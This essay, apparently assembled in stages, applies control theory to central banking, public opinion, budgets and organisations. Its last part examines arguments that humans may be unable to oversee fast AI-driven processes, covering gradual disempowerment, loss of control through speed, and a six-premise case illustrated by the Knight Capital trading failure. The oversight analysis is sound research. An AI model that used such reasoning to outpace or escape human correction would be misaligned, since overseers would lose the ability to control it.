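People and firms try to predict what a central bank will do, unlike the aircraft that McRuer's pilots adapted to. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that because people change their behavior when policy changes, economists cannot predict the effect of a new policy from relationships they observed under the old one.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment or output. With expectations included, a simple version is:

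π = πe + α · y

Here πe is the inflation people expect, and α is the effect of output on inflation. Suppose α is 0.5, people expect 2 per cent inflation, and the government holds output 2 per cent above normal. Inflation will be 3 per cent. If people then expect 3 per cent, the same level of output will produce 4 per cent the next year, and 5 per cent the year after if expectations rise again. A government that had observed only the first year would have thought it could keep the extra output with inflation just one point higher.

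Lucas went further and assumed that people use all the information they have rather than simply extrapolating. Actual and expected inflation then differ only because of surprises, and a policy that everyone foresees has no effect on output if prices can adjust at once. Scobie notes that in practice prices adjust slowly, so monetary policy does affect output for a time. He also reports that Phillips partly anticipated Lucas in 1956 by writing that the effect of a policy on foreign exchange would depend on how households and firms changed their behaviour.

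In the crossover model's terms, the controlled system (Yc) now depends on the controller (Yp). An engineer can measure an aircraft's response and then work out how the pilot should fly it, but an economist measures the economy's response under one particular policy, and that response can change when the policy does. The Gresham College lecture *Fine Tuning Out of Control* describes this as moving from controlling a known system to playing a game against people with their own goals.

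Firms' anticipation of policy can also help the controller. If firms are confident that the central bank will bring inflation back to 2 per cent, they have less reason to raise prices after a shock, and the bank can respond less strongly. Small movements in interest rates may therefore reflect the bank's reputation. A new bank without that reputation might lose control of inflation if it made the same small movements.

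Successful control also makes the economy harder to measure. Scobie describes work by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, who showed that a central bank which offsets changes in demand can hide the Phillips curve in the data. Inflation no longer rises with output, because the bank has prevented it. Anyone who fits an equation to the data may therefore recover the bank's behaviour instead of the economy's, which is McRuer and Krendel's pitfall.

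### The public as a thermostat

In the 1990s the political scientist Christopher Wlezien put the public in the position of the controller. When a room is too cold a thermostat calls for more heat, and it stops once the room is warm enough. Wlezien proposed that people ask for more spending when the government provides less than they want, and ask for less as it catches up:

R(t) = P*(t) − P(t)

P* is the public's preferred level of policy, P is the actual level, and R is the public's relative preference, meaning whether it wants more or less. Survey researchers measure R by asking people whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. They seldom ask for P*, because few people could name their preferred defence budget in dollars. The researchers therefore see the error but not the target, like a participant in compensatory tracking.

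Wlezien therefore estimated two equations:

R(t) = a + b₁ · P*(t) + b₂ · P(t) and P(t) − P(t − 1) = c + g · R(t − 1) + h · G(t − 1)

The public acts as a thermostat if b₂ is negative, meaning that people want less of an increase after spending has risen. Politicians respond to the public if g is positive. G stands for the party in power. R is measured in survey points and P in money, so neither coefficient is a gain by itself. Multiplying g by −b₂ gives the share of the gap that the whole loop closes in a year.

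If the public's preferred budget rises from 100 to 110 and spending closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap each year, spending rises to 104, then 106.4, then 107.8, and demands for more fade. With an extra year of delay, spending would pass 110 in the fourth year and reach about 111 in the fifth. In this form, the model is an integrator with a delay, like the tracking equation.

Wlezien found the negative response he expected in American opinion on defence and on a group of social programmes. He used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for P*, the preferred level of defence. In 1980 more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defence. By 1982, after Ronald Reagan had begun to increase military spending, only about three in ten did. This fits the model, but the Iran hostage crisis had also ended, and people may have wanted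 less defence as a result. Nobody observes P* directly, so the accuracy of the estimate of b₂ depends on how well the stand-in represents it.

Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later compared the United States, Britain and Canada. The public responded most clearly to policy on prominent issues, and politicians tended to respond to the public on the same issues. Responses were weaker where several levels of government shared responsibility, presumably because voters could not easily tell which level had done what.

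Research suggests that the thermostat operates only on some issues. In 2021 Mary Layton Atkinson, K. Elizabeth Coggins, James Stimson and Frank Baumgartner sorted trends in American opinion into three types. On issues that divide the parties, such as the size of government, opinion tends to move against the party in the White House. On questions of equality, such as women's roles and gay rights, opinion has moved in one direction for decades, regardless of which party governed. The third type, on issues that do not divide people by party, follows neither pattern.

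On immigration, American public opinion seems to act as a thermostat despite polarisation. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 per cent in 2024, under Joe Biden, to 30 per cent in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office and tightened enforcement. Among Republicans it fell from 88 to 48 per cent. Loyalty to Trump alone would not have made Republicans less eager for further cuts. They seem to have become less eager because they had received much of what they asked for.

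But Atkinson and colleagues think that on partisan issues many people infer the direction of policy from who is president. Opinion can then turn before policy has changed much. In that case people are responding to a cue, which is closer to Rasmussen's signs than to his signals. To distinguish responses to the cue from responses to policy, a researcher would need cases in which a president's policy went against the party's reputation.

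The thermostatic model therefore passes the first test on prominent issues, although there is some doubt about whether people respond to policy or to party. Its stability varies between issues and countries. Responsiveness increases with the importance of an issue, but McRuer's subjects adjusted to the sensitivity of the machine, and nobody has shown that voters do the same. The remnant is hard to judge because surveys add sampling error and there are few years of data.

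### Budgets that hardly move, then jump

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner collected annual percentage changes in spending for many categories of the US budget since the late 1940s and found a pattern that seems to conflict with any smooth controller. A great many of the changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would contain. In 2009 they and colleagues, including Wlezien and Soroka, reported a similar pattern in several other democracies and called it a general law of public budgets.

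If the inputs to a linear controller with constant gain follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), its outputs do too, even with a Gaussian remnant added. The table compares a bell curve with a double exponential of the same standard deviation, a simple distribution that has a sharper peak and longer tails.

| Size of the annual change | Bell curve | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter of a standard deviation | 20% of changes | 30% of changes |
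| More than four standard deviations | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 286 |

Among a few thousand budget changes, the bell curve would produce almost none of the second kind, while the other curve would produce about a dozen. The constant-gain model with Gaussian inputs and remnant is clearly wrong about these budgets.

Defenders of the linear model could drop the assumption that inputs follow a bell curve. Wars, recessions and epidemics do not, so even a government that responded to them linearly would sometimes make huge changes. Combining different programmes can also create long tails, even if the changes in each programme follow a bell curve. Suppose annual changes have a standard deviation of 5 per cent in half the programmes and 20 per cent in the other half. The combined record then has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 5.3, compared with 3 for a single bell curve.

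Jones and Baumgartner preferred another explanation, which they called friction. Politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time, and laws and procedures make any change difficult. A government therefore leaves a growing error alone until it becomes too large to ignore, and then makes a big correction. Suppose the right budget for a programme drifts up or down at random by about 1 per cent a year, and the government acts only when the gap exceeds 3 per cent. It would change the budget about once every 13 years, by about 3.6 per cent, and leave it unchanged in between.

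This government corrects every error eventually, so its spending follows what is needed over several decades, and a regression could find a fairly large average gain. In any single year, however, its gain is either zero or one. The thermostatic model and the budget pattern can both be right because Wlezien measured the average relation between opinion and spending, while Jones and Baumgartner examined individual budget changes.

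In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared stages of American policymaking to separate the effects of friction from those of unusual inputs, such as wars and recessions. The distributions had longer tails at the later stages, where more people have to agree, and budgets had the longest of all. If unusual inputs were the whole explanation, the tails should be about as long at the early stages as at the late ones. The comparison favours friction, but it is imperfect because election results and congressional hearings are not measured in the same units as budgets.

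Budgets do worst on the four tests. Governments may correct errors, but with a delay that depends on how large the error has become. Their response to a given error varies with whether the threshold has been reached and what else politicians are attending to. There is no evidence that the gain adapts to the process, and much of the interesting behaviour, the rare large jumps, ends up in the remnant. A threshold model does better because it treats these jumps as the way a government corrects errors, though somebody still has to specify the right budget.

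### When people disagree about the target

Mayntz, in *Steering*, describes political steering as a deliberate attempt to direct society or parts of it, which requires someone to steer and a direction to steer in. In a tracking experiment, the experimenter provides the target. Central banks come close to this arrangement: Congress gave the Fed the goals of stable prices and high employment, and the Fed's own committee later defined stable prices as 2 per cent inflation. Having these targets may explain much of the Taylor rule's success.

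Even then, the goals do not determine how much weight each one should get. Suppose inflation is 4 per cent, output is 4 per cent below trend and the interest rate is 4 per cent. Taylor's original rule gives a rate of 5 per cent, so the bank should raise it, but a later version that puts twice as much weight on output gives 3 per cent, so the bank should cut it. Two committee members could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about the sign of the error.

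Deutsch recognised that governments change their goals, gradually as the population and the political elite change, or suddenly in a revolution. He treated such changes as a sign that a society can learn. But a goal can also appear to change when nobody has learned anything. If half the voters want to spend 10 billion on a programme and the other half want to spend 20 billion, and the parties alternate in power every four years, spending will swing between the two with a period of eight years. An analyst who applied the tracking equation would conclude that the government had a delay of two years and was correcting too hard.

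Surveys can hide the same disagreement. When spending is 15 billion, half the public will say it is too high and half will say it is too low. The usual measure subtracts one share from the other and gives zero, the same result as if everyone were content with the spending.

With three options, a majority may have no consistent target. For example, three equal groups might vote on a railway. The first prefers a large network, then a small one, then none. The second prefers a small network, then none, then a large one. The third thinks a railway is worth having only if it is done properly, so it prefers none, then a large network, then a small one. A majority prefers the large network to the small one, another prefers the small one to none, and a third prefers none to the large one. Whichever option the government chooses, two thirds of the voters would prefer a particular alternative. If the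 government corrected that "error" each time, it would cycle through the three options without any voter changing their mind.

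## Limits that bind any controller

Some mathematical results about control apply to anyone who acts on old information through measures that take time to work, whether they respond smoothly, by rule of thumb or after a committee vote. They apply to a government that cycles through three plans for a railway and to one whose budget jumps once a decade, though neither behaves like an integrator with a delay. These results can support an argument that someone is too slow to control a process, without any evidence from pilots, provided the kind of slowness is clear.

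### Three things called bandwidth

"Bandwidth" can mean the range of frequencies a controller can follow, a data rate in bits per second, or the number of cases an office can handle in a day.

Suppose a town's planning office decides 40 applications a day, and a change in its standards takes 30 days to affect what people build. If the office approves half the applications, each decision carries one bit of information, or 40 bits a day. If it approves 95 per cent, its decisions are easier to guess and carry only 0.29 bits each on average, or about 11 bits a day. If the office adjusts its standards in proportion to the surplus or shortage of buildings, the tracking equation's stability limit prevents it from countering swings faster than about one every 120 days.

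Hiring twice as many officers could double the number of cases and bits, but the 30-day delay would remain, and with it the 120-day limit. Evidence about one kind of bandwidth is therefore not evidence about the others. The kinds are connected, though, because an overloaded office slows down. If 44 applications arrive each day, the backlog grows by four a day, and after 100 days a new applicant waits ten days longer.

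Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, finds a similar confusion in discussions of brain–computer interfaces. "Bandwidth" can refer to how many signals the electrodes record, how much a computer can decode from them, or how quickly the user can choose and confirm what to express. Adding electrodes increases the number of signals recorded but may do little to help the user choose faster. Giving a supervisor more screens could likewise do little to speed up their decisions.

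### Delay and growth

A controller with a long delay can usually stay out of trouble by correcting gently, as long as the error does not grow by itself. If it does grow, the correction also has to outpace the growth. The simplest case is:

dx/dt = λ · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance from the target, λ is the rate at which x grows without correction, k is the gain, and τ is the total delay between a change in x and the effect of the correction.

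If k is no larger than λ, the correction never catches up. If k is too large, x swings more and more widely. At the boundary, x follows a sine wave of some frequency ω, which satisfies the equation only if λ = k · cos(ωτ) and ω = k · sin(ωτ). Dividing one condition by the other gives:

tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (λτ)

For the slowest such swing, ωτ lies between zero and a quarter of a cycle. The tangent of an angle in that range is larger than the angle in radians, so λτ must be below 1. The range of gains that work shrinks to nothing as λτ approaches 1, and no gain works beyond 1. A quantity that doubles every T months has a growth rate of 0.693/T, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

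McRuer's subjects met this condition easily. Their runaway dot had a growth rate of 2 per second, so it doubled its distance from the line every 0.35 seconds. With a typical delay of 0.13 seconds, λτ was 0.26.

Suppose a quantity is 100 units above its target, the excess doubles every four months if uncorrected, and corrections take 12 months to work. λτ is then about 2.1, so proportional correction must fail. By the time the first correction takes effect, the excess is 800 units and growing by 139 a month. If the gain is just high enough to stop that growth, the corrections keep getting stronger, because each one responds to the excess 12 months earlier, when it was still growing. The excess disappears before month 18, but the corrections continue, and by month 24 the quantity is about 6,900 units below its target.

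If the quantity instead doubles every 12 months and the delay is four months, λτ is about 0.23. An excess of 100 grows only to 126 by the time the first correction arrives. Any gain between about 6 and 36 per cent of the reported excess per month will then bring the quantity back to its target.

These results apply to a controller that responds only to the size of the error. One that also responds to how fast the error is changing, as McRuer's subjects learned to do with some machines, can cope with a λτ of up to 2. Even this controller would narrowly fail in the first example.

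### What prediction can and cannot do

A controller that knows the process can do much better by acting on a forecast. It predicts how far the quantity will have moved by the time a correction arrives, and subtracts the effect of corrections already under way, like the beer players who remembered their supply line. With an accurate forecast, a controller can stabilise the process however long the delay.

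In the first example, a controller that sees an excess of 100 would forecast an excess of 800 in a year and order a correction of that size. This prevents the swings, but the excess still grows eightfold before the correction takes effect. An unforeseen disturbance will always grow this much, because no correction can take effect sooner.

The forecast also magnifies mistakes. If the real excess was 110, a measurement error of 10 units becomes a forecast error of 80. If the real doubling time is three and a half months instead of four, an excess of 100 will become 1,077, and the correction will be 277 units too small. In general, a measurement error grows by a factor of exp(λτ), doubling once for each doubling time in the delay.

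This factor limits any feedback controller, whatever forecasting method it uses. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain it with a person balancing a stick on one hand. The stick falls away from the vertical at a rate p that depends on its length. They show that errors in what the person sees are amplified, in the worst case, by at least exp(pτ), whatever the brain does with the information. Their proof treats the stick as a linear system, which is reasonable while it is nearly upright.

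A light stick 1.5 metres long has a p of about 3.1 per second. With a visual delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle take as typical, the minimum amplification is about 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long, the minimum is about 6.5. Short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster.

The minimum also depends on where the person looks. The figure of 2.6 assumes that they watch a point at least two thirds of the way up the stick. If they look only a third of the way up, the stick can swing while that point hardly moves, and by Leong and Doyle's formula the minimum rises to about 15 for the same stick and delay. A manager with a poorly chosen indicator might therefore gain more from a better one than from faster reports.

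Prediction can still be well worth using when the process is familiar. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* simulates animals of different sizes recovering their posture after a push. With feedback, recovery took about 7.7 times as long as the nervous system's delay. With feedforward, the smaller animals recovered up to 3.8 times faster, while the largest gained much less because they had more weight to move. The simulated feedforward controller had a good model of the animal's body, whereas few managers have an equally good model of a market.

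### How many bits control requires

Late information is one problem, and too little information is another. Suppose a quantity doubles its distance from the target every day, and an observer sends the controller one message a day. Just after a message, the controller knows the quantity to within a range of width L. By the next day that range has doubled, and unpredictable disturbances have widened it by a further w. If the observer can choose from N different messages, the next one narrows the range to:

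(2L + w) / N

With two possible messages (one bit), the range grows by w/2 every day. With three messages it settles at w, and with ten at w/8. Keeping one such quantity within a bounded range therefore takes slightly more than one bit per doubling time.

Engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem. They describe a linear system as a combination of modes, which are patterns of change that each grow or shrink at their own rate. If mode i grows by a factor aᵢ in each time step, the controller needs a data rate R, in bits per step, of more than

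R > Σ log₂ aᵢ

where the sum covers only the growing modes. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter proved one of the more general versions for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans proved a version for noisy systems.

Controlling a slowly growing process requires only a low data rate. Controlling a thousand modes that each double every day takes just over 1,000 bits a day. A person could produce that in under two minutes at ten bits per second, a common estimate for human behaviour. It would take ten modes that double every second, or 864,000 that double every day, to use all of that person's output. Someone who argues from the data rate alone that people cannot control a slowly growing process has probably confused the number of bits with the number of cases.

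But the theorem describes a nearly perfect controller. According to lecture notes from Caltech, it assumes no limits on memory or processing. The sender has to remember everything that has happened so far and encode each new observation as efficiently as possible. For people, this is most of the work. If it takes five minutes to read about each of the thousand modes and decide what to report, one day's messages take 83 hours to prepare and less than two minutes to send.

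*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves that the observations must also provide information about the growing part of the system at least as fast as that part expands. Information about the rest of the system does not count towards this rate.

The basic theorem also assumes that the controller knows how the process works. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) finds that when the controller lacks this knowledge, the required rate depends on both how fast the process grows and how uncertain it is. For example, if an excess of 100 could grow by a factor between 1.8 and 2.2, it could end up anywhere from 180 to 220, so the uncertain growth alone adds a 40-unit range that later messages have to narrow.

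A transmission error that goes unnoticed for ten days in a process that doubles daily grows about a thousandfold. The receiver therefore has to correct errors in old messages faster than their effects grow. Enough channel capacity by the usual measure does not guarantee this. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter use a stricter measure that does, and show that each growing mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

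Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the error stays within some limit, which could be very large. A central bank that kept inflation within a thousand percentage points of its target would meet this standard. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the size of the disturbances affects the minimum rate needed for a chosen level of performance, but not the minimum rate needed for this weak kind of stability. A fixed delay doesn't raise the minimum rate for stability either, but it multiplies the remaining uncertainty, so the error can stay bounded and still be far too large to accept.

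The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that control will fail than for showing that it will succeed. A controller that receives less than the minimum will fail, but one that receives a hundred times the minimum may fail too. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that remains perfectly predictable after a fault while following the wrong path.

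### Ten bits per second

The figure of ten bits per second comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). The paper estimates how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist's output is about ten bits per second.

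Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks where movement could hardly be the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so one record holder who inspected it for about 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second. Other rates range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance.

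The figure of about ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. Zheng and Meister list 13 bits per second for following spoken English and 39 for speaking, although people usually speak at a rate that others can follow. The two figures rest on different estimates of how predictable language is. The discrepancy hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's main question, why the senses gather about a hundred million times as much information as behaviour seems to use.

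Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, commented on the estimate in The New York Times (2024). He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's summary, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply disputing that ten bits per second is a limit on the whole brain.

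Both sides can be right, because they count different things. Someone walking over rough ground makes many rapid corrections at each step but only occasionally chooses where to go. Jiang interprets the ten bits as the rate of such high-level choices, which the body and the lower levels of the nervous system then carry out. This is another case of layered control. The rate of deliberate choices is usually the relevant one for someone who supervises a process, so Sauerbrei's objection does little to raise the supervisor's limit.

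The more serious difficulty is that Zheng and Meister's examples are fast, practised tasks with a clear measure of success. A regulator who spends six months deciding whether to approve a drug produces at most one bit by answering yes or no, and a faster keyboard would not speed up the decision. Ten bits per second is a reasonable ceiling on what a person can express deliberately, but the actual rate is far lower in most work that involves judgement.

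Even a few bits can have a large effect if the recipient already knows what to do with them. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal between people who share a language and a history. Similarly, a minister who chooses one of eight prepared emergency plans sends only three bits, but thousands of people may then know what to do. People had to supply the information in the plans, but they could do so in advance and in parallel.

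Working in parallel also lets organisations get around a limit on individuals. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if a person could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at ten bits per second. A ministry with a thousand officials can do something like that, provided their decisions don't depend on one another. If every decision needs the minister's signature, the ministry's output is limited to what the minister can read and sign.

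### Requisite variety

The data-rate theorem assumes that a controller can make whatever correction it calculates. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, considered what happens when the choice of actions is limited. He called the number of distinct states something can be in its *variety*. In its simplest form, his law of requisite variety, from 1956, is:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

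Suppose a factory can suffer 12 different faults and its staff know four repairs. If each repair gives a different result for every fault, the staff can't limit the possible results to fewer than three, even if they always choose the best repair. To get the same good result every time, they would need 12 repairs. Ashby pointed out that this law, the law of requisite variety, is related to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove.

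Under this law, even staff who can identify all 12 faults instantly still need a suitable response to each. More sensors and faster reports would help with the data-rate limit but would not give staff more responses.

The condition about different results is essential because one response often deals with many disturbances. A fire can start in an office in many ways, but the staff need only leave the building. Only the number of disturbances that require *different* responses matters, and this number need not increase as a system becomes more complicated. People can also combine responses. Ten successive yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 combinations, so a controller's variety depends on how much time it has.

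Some disturbances need no response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* disputes the common summary that "only variety can destroy variety", because a buffer can also reduce variety. Thick walls keep a house warm through many kinds of weather without anyone adjusting the heating. The paper also describes a bacterium that has only two actions, moving randomly more often or less often, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

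Counting a controller's responses can also make it look more capable than it is. A central bank that can set its interest rate from 0 to 10 per cent in quarter-point steps has 41 options. But changing the rate pushes inflation and output in the same direction, while a supply shock pushes them in opposite directions, so none of the 41 will correct both. Two independent policy tools with a few settings each could do better.

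Applying the law to a society requires a list of disturbances, a list of responses and a standard for acceptable outcomes. Anyone can change the answer by dividing the lists more finely, for example by counting unemployment as fifty regional problems instead of one. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers the law's use for institutions and nations "more art than science". That seems fair for most such uses, though not for a case like the factory, where someone has made the lists for practical reasons and can check them.

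### Applying the limits to a society

These results hold whether or not people behave like McRuer's pilots, but applying them requires a description of the process that defines what each symbol stands for. In a society, producing that description can be as hard as measuring a human gain.

The delay limit can be applied only to a quantity whose size and growth rate, λ, can be measured. The number of people with an infectious disease is a reasonable candidate, although reported cases may miss most of them. "Social trust" or "political extremism" is much harder to measure, because different surveys may give conflicting results about whether it is growing. Without a value for λ, nobody can say whether a 12-month delay is too long.

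The calculation also requires the growth rate to stay roughly constant over the period it covers. An epidemic slows as people become immune, and it may slow sooner if the news leads people to stay at home. A linear model can be accurate near the target and wrong further away. According to the survey of the data-rate theorem, holding a nonlinear system's state near one point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. In a linear system, similar methods handle all three.

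Someone also has to choose a target and keep to it long enough. When voters disagree about the target, as they did over the railway, a faster government might only reverse its predecessor's policies sooner.

Finally, a controller can make corrections only up to some maximum size, whereas the equation for the delay limit assumes they can be as large as necessary. Suppose an infection grows by 10 per cent a day and health workers can find and isolate at most 100 people a day. They can bring the outbreak under control while there are fewer than 1,000 cases. Once it passes 1,000, new infections outnumber the people they isolate, and the outbreak keeps growing even if every report is immediate and correct. More workers or anything that slowed the spread would help, but a shorter delay would help only if it allowed the workers to act before the outbreak reached 1,000 cases.

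## Arguments about humans steering AI-driven processes

Writers who doubt that people can supervise fast AI systems usually say that people are too slow. Some mean that a person cannot react in time, others that nobody can work out what has gone wrong before the damage is done, and others that governments need years to pass a law. These delays range from a fraction of a second to most of a decade, so each argument needs its own evidence.

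### Wiener's warning

Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", and gave the example of a driver who cannot react in time to avoid a wall.

The example overstates the importance of speed, because a driver's safety depends on how much warning there is compared with the time needed to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres during a one-second reaction, but the driver can still stop in time if they see the wall from 300 metres away.

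Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action", so the power to stop a machine is useless to people who do not know that they should stop it. He compared them with patients who have locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. He also imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This could happen even in a slow factory, and a monthly count of unsold bottles would have prevented it.

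Wiener thought machines that learn made the problem worse because their programmers might not understand them in time. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat their programmers. In control terms, he recommended feedforward. If nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, he argued, people should make quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

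Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, but he cites no experiments on operators in this paper. He uses the car as an analogy, and the ataxia and the bottle factory as informal examples of a limit on any controller. He also thought similar problems arise when the person is the faster partner, as when a scientist tries to judge the development of science, which takes many lifetimes.

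### Loss of control through speed

AI Impacts' 2024 wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* gives a more general version. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) It argues that AI may change technology and society very rapidly, and that faster change leaves people with less control because "humans need time to make non-random choices". Events could move so fast that people play almost no part in them, and a future that people do not help to choose is likely to be bad for them.

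The page cites no operator research or mathematical limits. It uses a car's stopping distance as an illustration, as Wiener did. It also lists four things that "speed" could mean: AI systems act faster than the people they replace, developers produce new AI faster than earlier technologies were developed, AI speeds up the invention of other things such as weapons, or society changes faster as a result. An operator's reaction time could matter only in the first case. In the others, the delay is in how companies, regulators and voters respond.

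AI Impacts gives five counterarguments. AI may not speed things up much more than other technologies do. Deliberate steering may play only a small part in whether civilisations survive. The argument seems to apply to a wide range of technologies, and may not pick out the dangerous ones. A prediction as extreme as the destruction of humanity needs especially strong evidence. AI will probably also help people detect and respond to risks faster.

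People can keep a growing error under control only if its growth rate multiplied by their response time stays below a limit. If AI made errors grow ten times as fast and responses ten times as quick, this product would stay the same and people would be no worse off. But AI may not speed up every part of a response. Suppose a response takes ten days, with eight days of analysis that AI could do and two days in which people discuss what they want. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the response takes 2.8 days. If the error also grows ten times as fast, the product is 2.8 times what it was before.

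### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. Part of their argument is about speed. They expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt. They also expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that do not. For the claim about oversight, they cite an earlier essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, not research on operators.

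Kulveit and colleagues' main argument would still apply if AI were slow. They think that institutions serve people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. One of their examples is states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens even though the money does not arrive too fast for anyone to react to. If this argument is right, institutions that needed people less would also respond less to their corrections, however quickly people made them.

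*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs its own support, because some of the same accounts predict that AI will weaken the economic and political systems that pay for its development.

### Arguments that cite control theory or operators

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use general results about control. They argue that to control a system, people must either define in advance what it may do or judge its actions as they happen. The pumps in a fuel injector work too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers set strict limits in advance. They can do this because they understand the pumps and can list their operating conditions. This approach fails if the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system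 can do. Having a person approve each decision may then give only the appearance of control.

*The oversight paradox*, published by the World Economic Forum in July 2026, draws on operator research to argue that people keep the skill to supervise a task by practising the task, which AI now does instead. Bainbridge made the same point about process operators in 1983. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots trusted faulty automation, with error rates of about 55 per cent even when they had the information to check it. It then extends this finding to radiologists and lawyers, but supports the extension only with imagined examples. The pilots' error rate does not carry over to legal work on contracts, though lawyers may have the same tendency to trust faulty automation.

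### The argument as premises

Combining these versions gives a stronger argument than any of them makes alone.

| | Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations will let AI systems run important processes too fast for people to follow each step. | An empirical claim about institutions |
| 2 | If an error does its damage before a correction can take effect, the correction cannot prevent that damage. | A limit for any controller |
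| 3 | In some of these processes, people will take too long to notice an error, find its cause and agree on a response. | An empirical claim about institutions |
| 4 | People will not be able to set adequate limits in advance, because they cannot foresee enough of what might go wrong. | A limit for any controller (requisite variety), plus an empirical claim about how many different faults there are |
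| 5 | Automatic overseers will not make up for this. | An empirical claim about how well they work and how institutions use them |
| 6 | Competition will stop organisations from slowing these processes down, and governments will act too late to make them. | An empirical claim about institutions |

If all six are true, some AI-driven processes will do damage that people cannot prevent. To conclude that humanity will permanently lose control, one would also have to show that the damage spreads and that nobody can undo it.

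None of the premises depends on the tracking model. The model could support premise 3 if a person were correcting a continuous error by hand, as when steering a car. In most other cases, the 0.3-second delay is a tiny part of the time people need to respond. Premise 2 is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the empirical claims, which may be true of some processes but not others.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

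On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program that sent orders to stock markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, reports that a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 and which no longer checked whether an order had been filled. When the market opened, this function kept sending orders. Knight made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and built up some $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

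Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But the account held positions from several sources, and their monitoring screen lagged and did not display the limits, so they could not quickly tell what was causing the problem. The technical staff searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse, which would have happened sooner if they had reached the same diagnosis faster.

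A human reaction time of 0.3 seconds is about one nine-thousandth of 45 minutes. The limit on delay for errors that grow by themselves does not apply either, because the unwanted trades did not produce further trades. Each extra minute added about $10 million to the loss on average, rather than multiplying it.

Knight also had a warning. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost twice as long to act before the incident as the incident lasted. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

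According to the SEC, Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting works for many faults, so they could have done it first and looked for the cause afterwards. An automatic limit would have been faster. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had linked it to the program that sent the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by that much, on average, in less than a second. One of the firm's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

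Knight therefore supports premise 3 but not premise 4, because suitable limits existed but the firm had not connected them. The SEC had also made its rule in time. It adopted a requirement for preset limits in 2010, and the whole rule had been in force since the end of November 2011, eight months before the incident. But the SEC was late in enforcing the rule. It announced a $12 million settlement 14 months after the incident, in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

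### Halting a market by rule

US stock exchanges use limits of this kind for the whole market. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted trading in this way four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

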